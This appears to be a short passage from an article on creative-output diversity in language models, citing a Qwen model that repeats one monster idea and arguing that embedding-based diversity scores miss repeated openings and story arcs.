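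Samuel and colleagues asked the post-trained Qwen model ten times to invent a monster for a game set underground, and every time it described a translucent spirit of a lost child. This is the kind of repetition they set out to fix. A model trained to keep its answers far apart in meaning might offer a fungus, a blind miner and a living map. Its embedding-based diversity score would rise sharply even if all three answers opened with a description of silence and ended with quiet hope. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of arcs and openings for verbalized sampling or ReDiPO.
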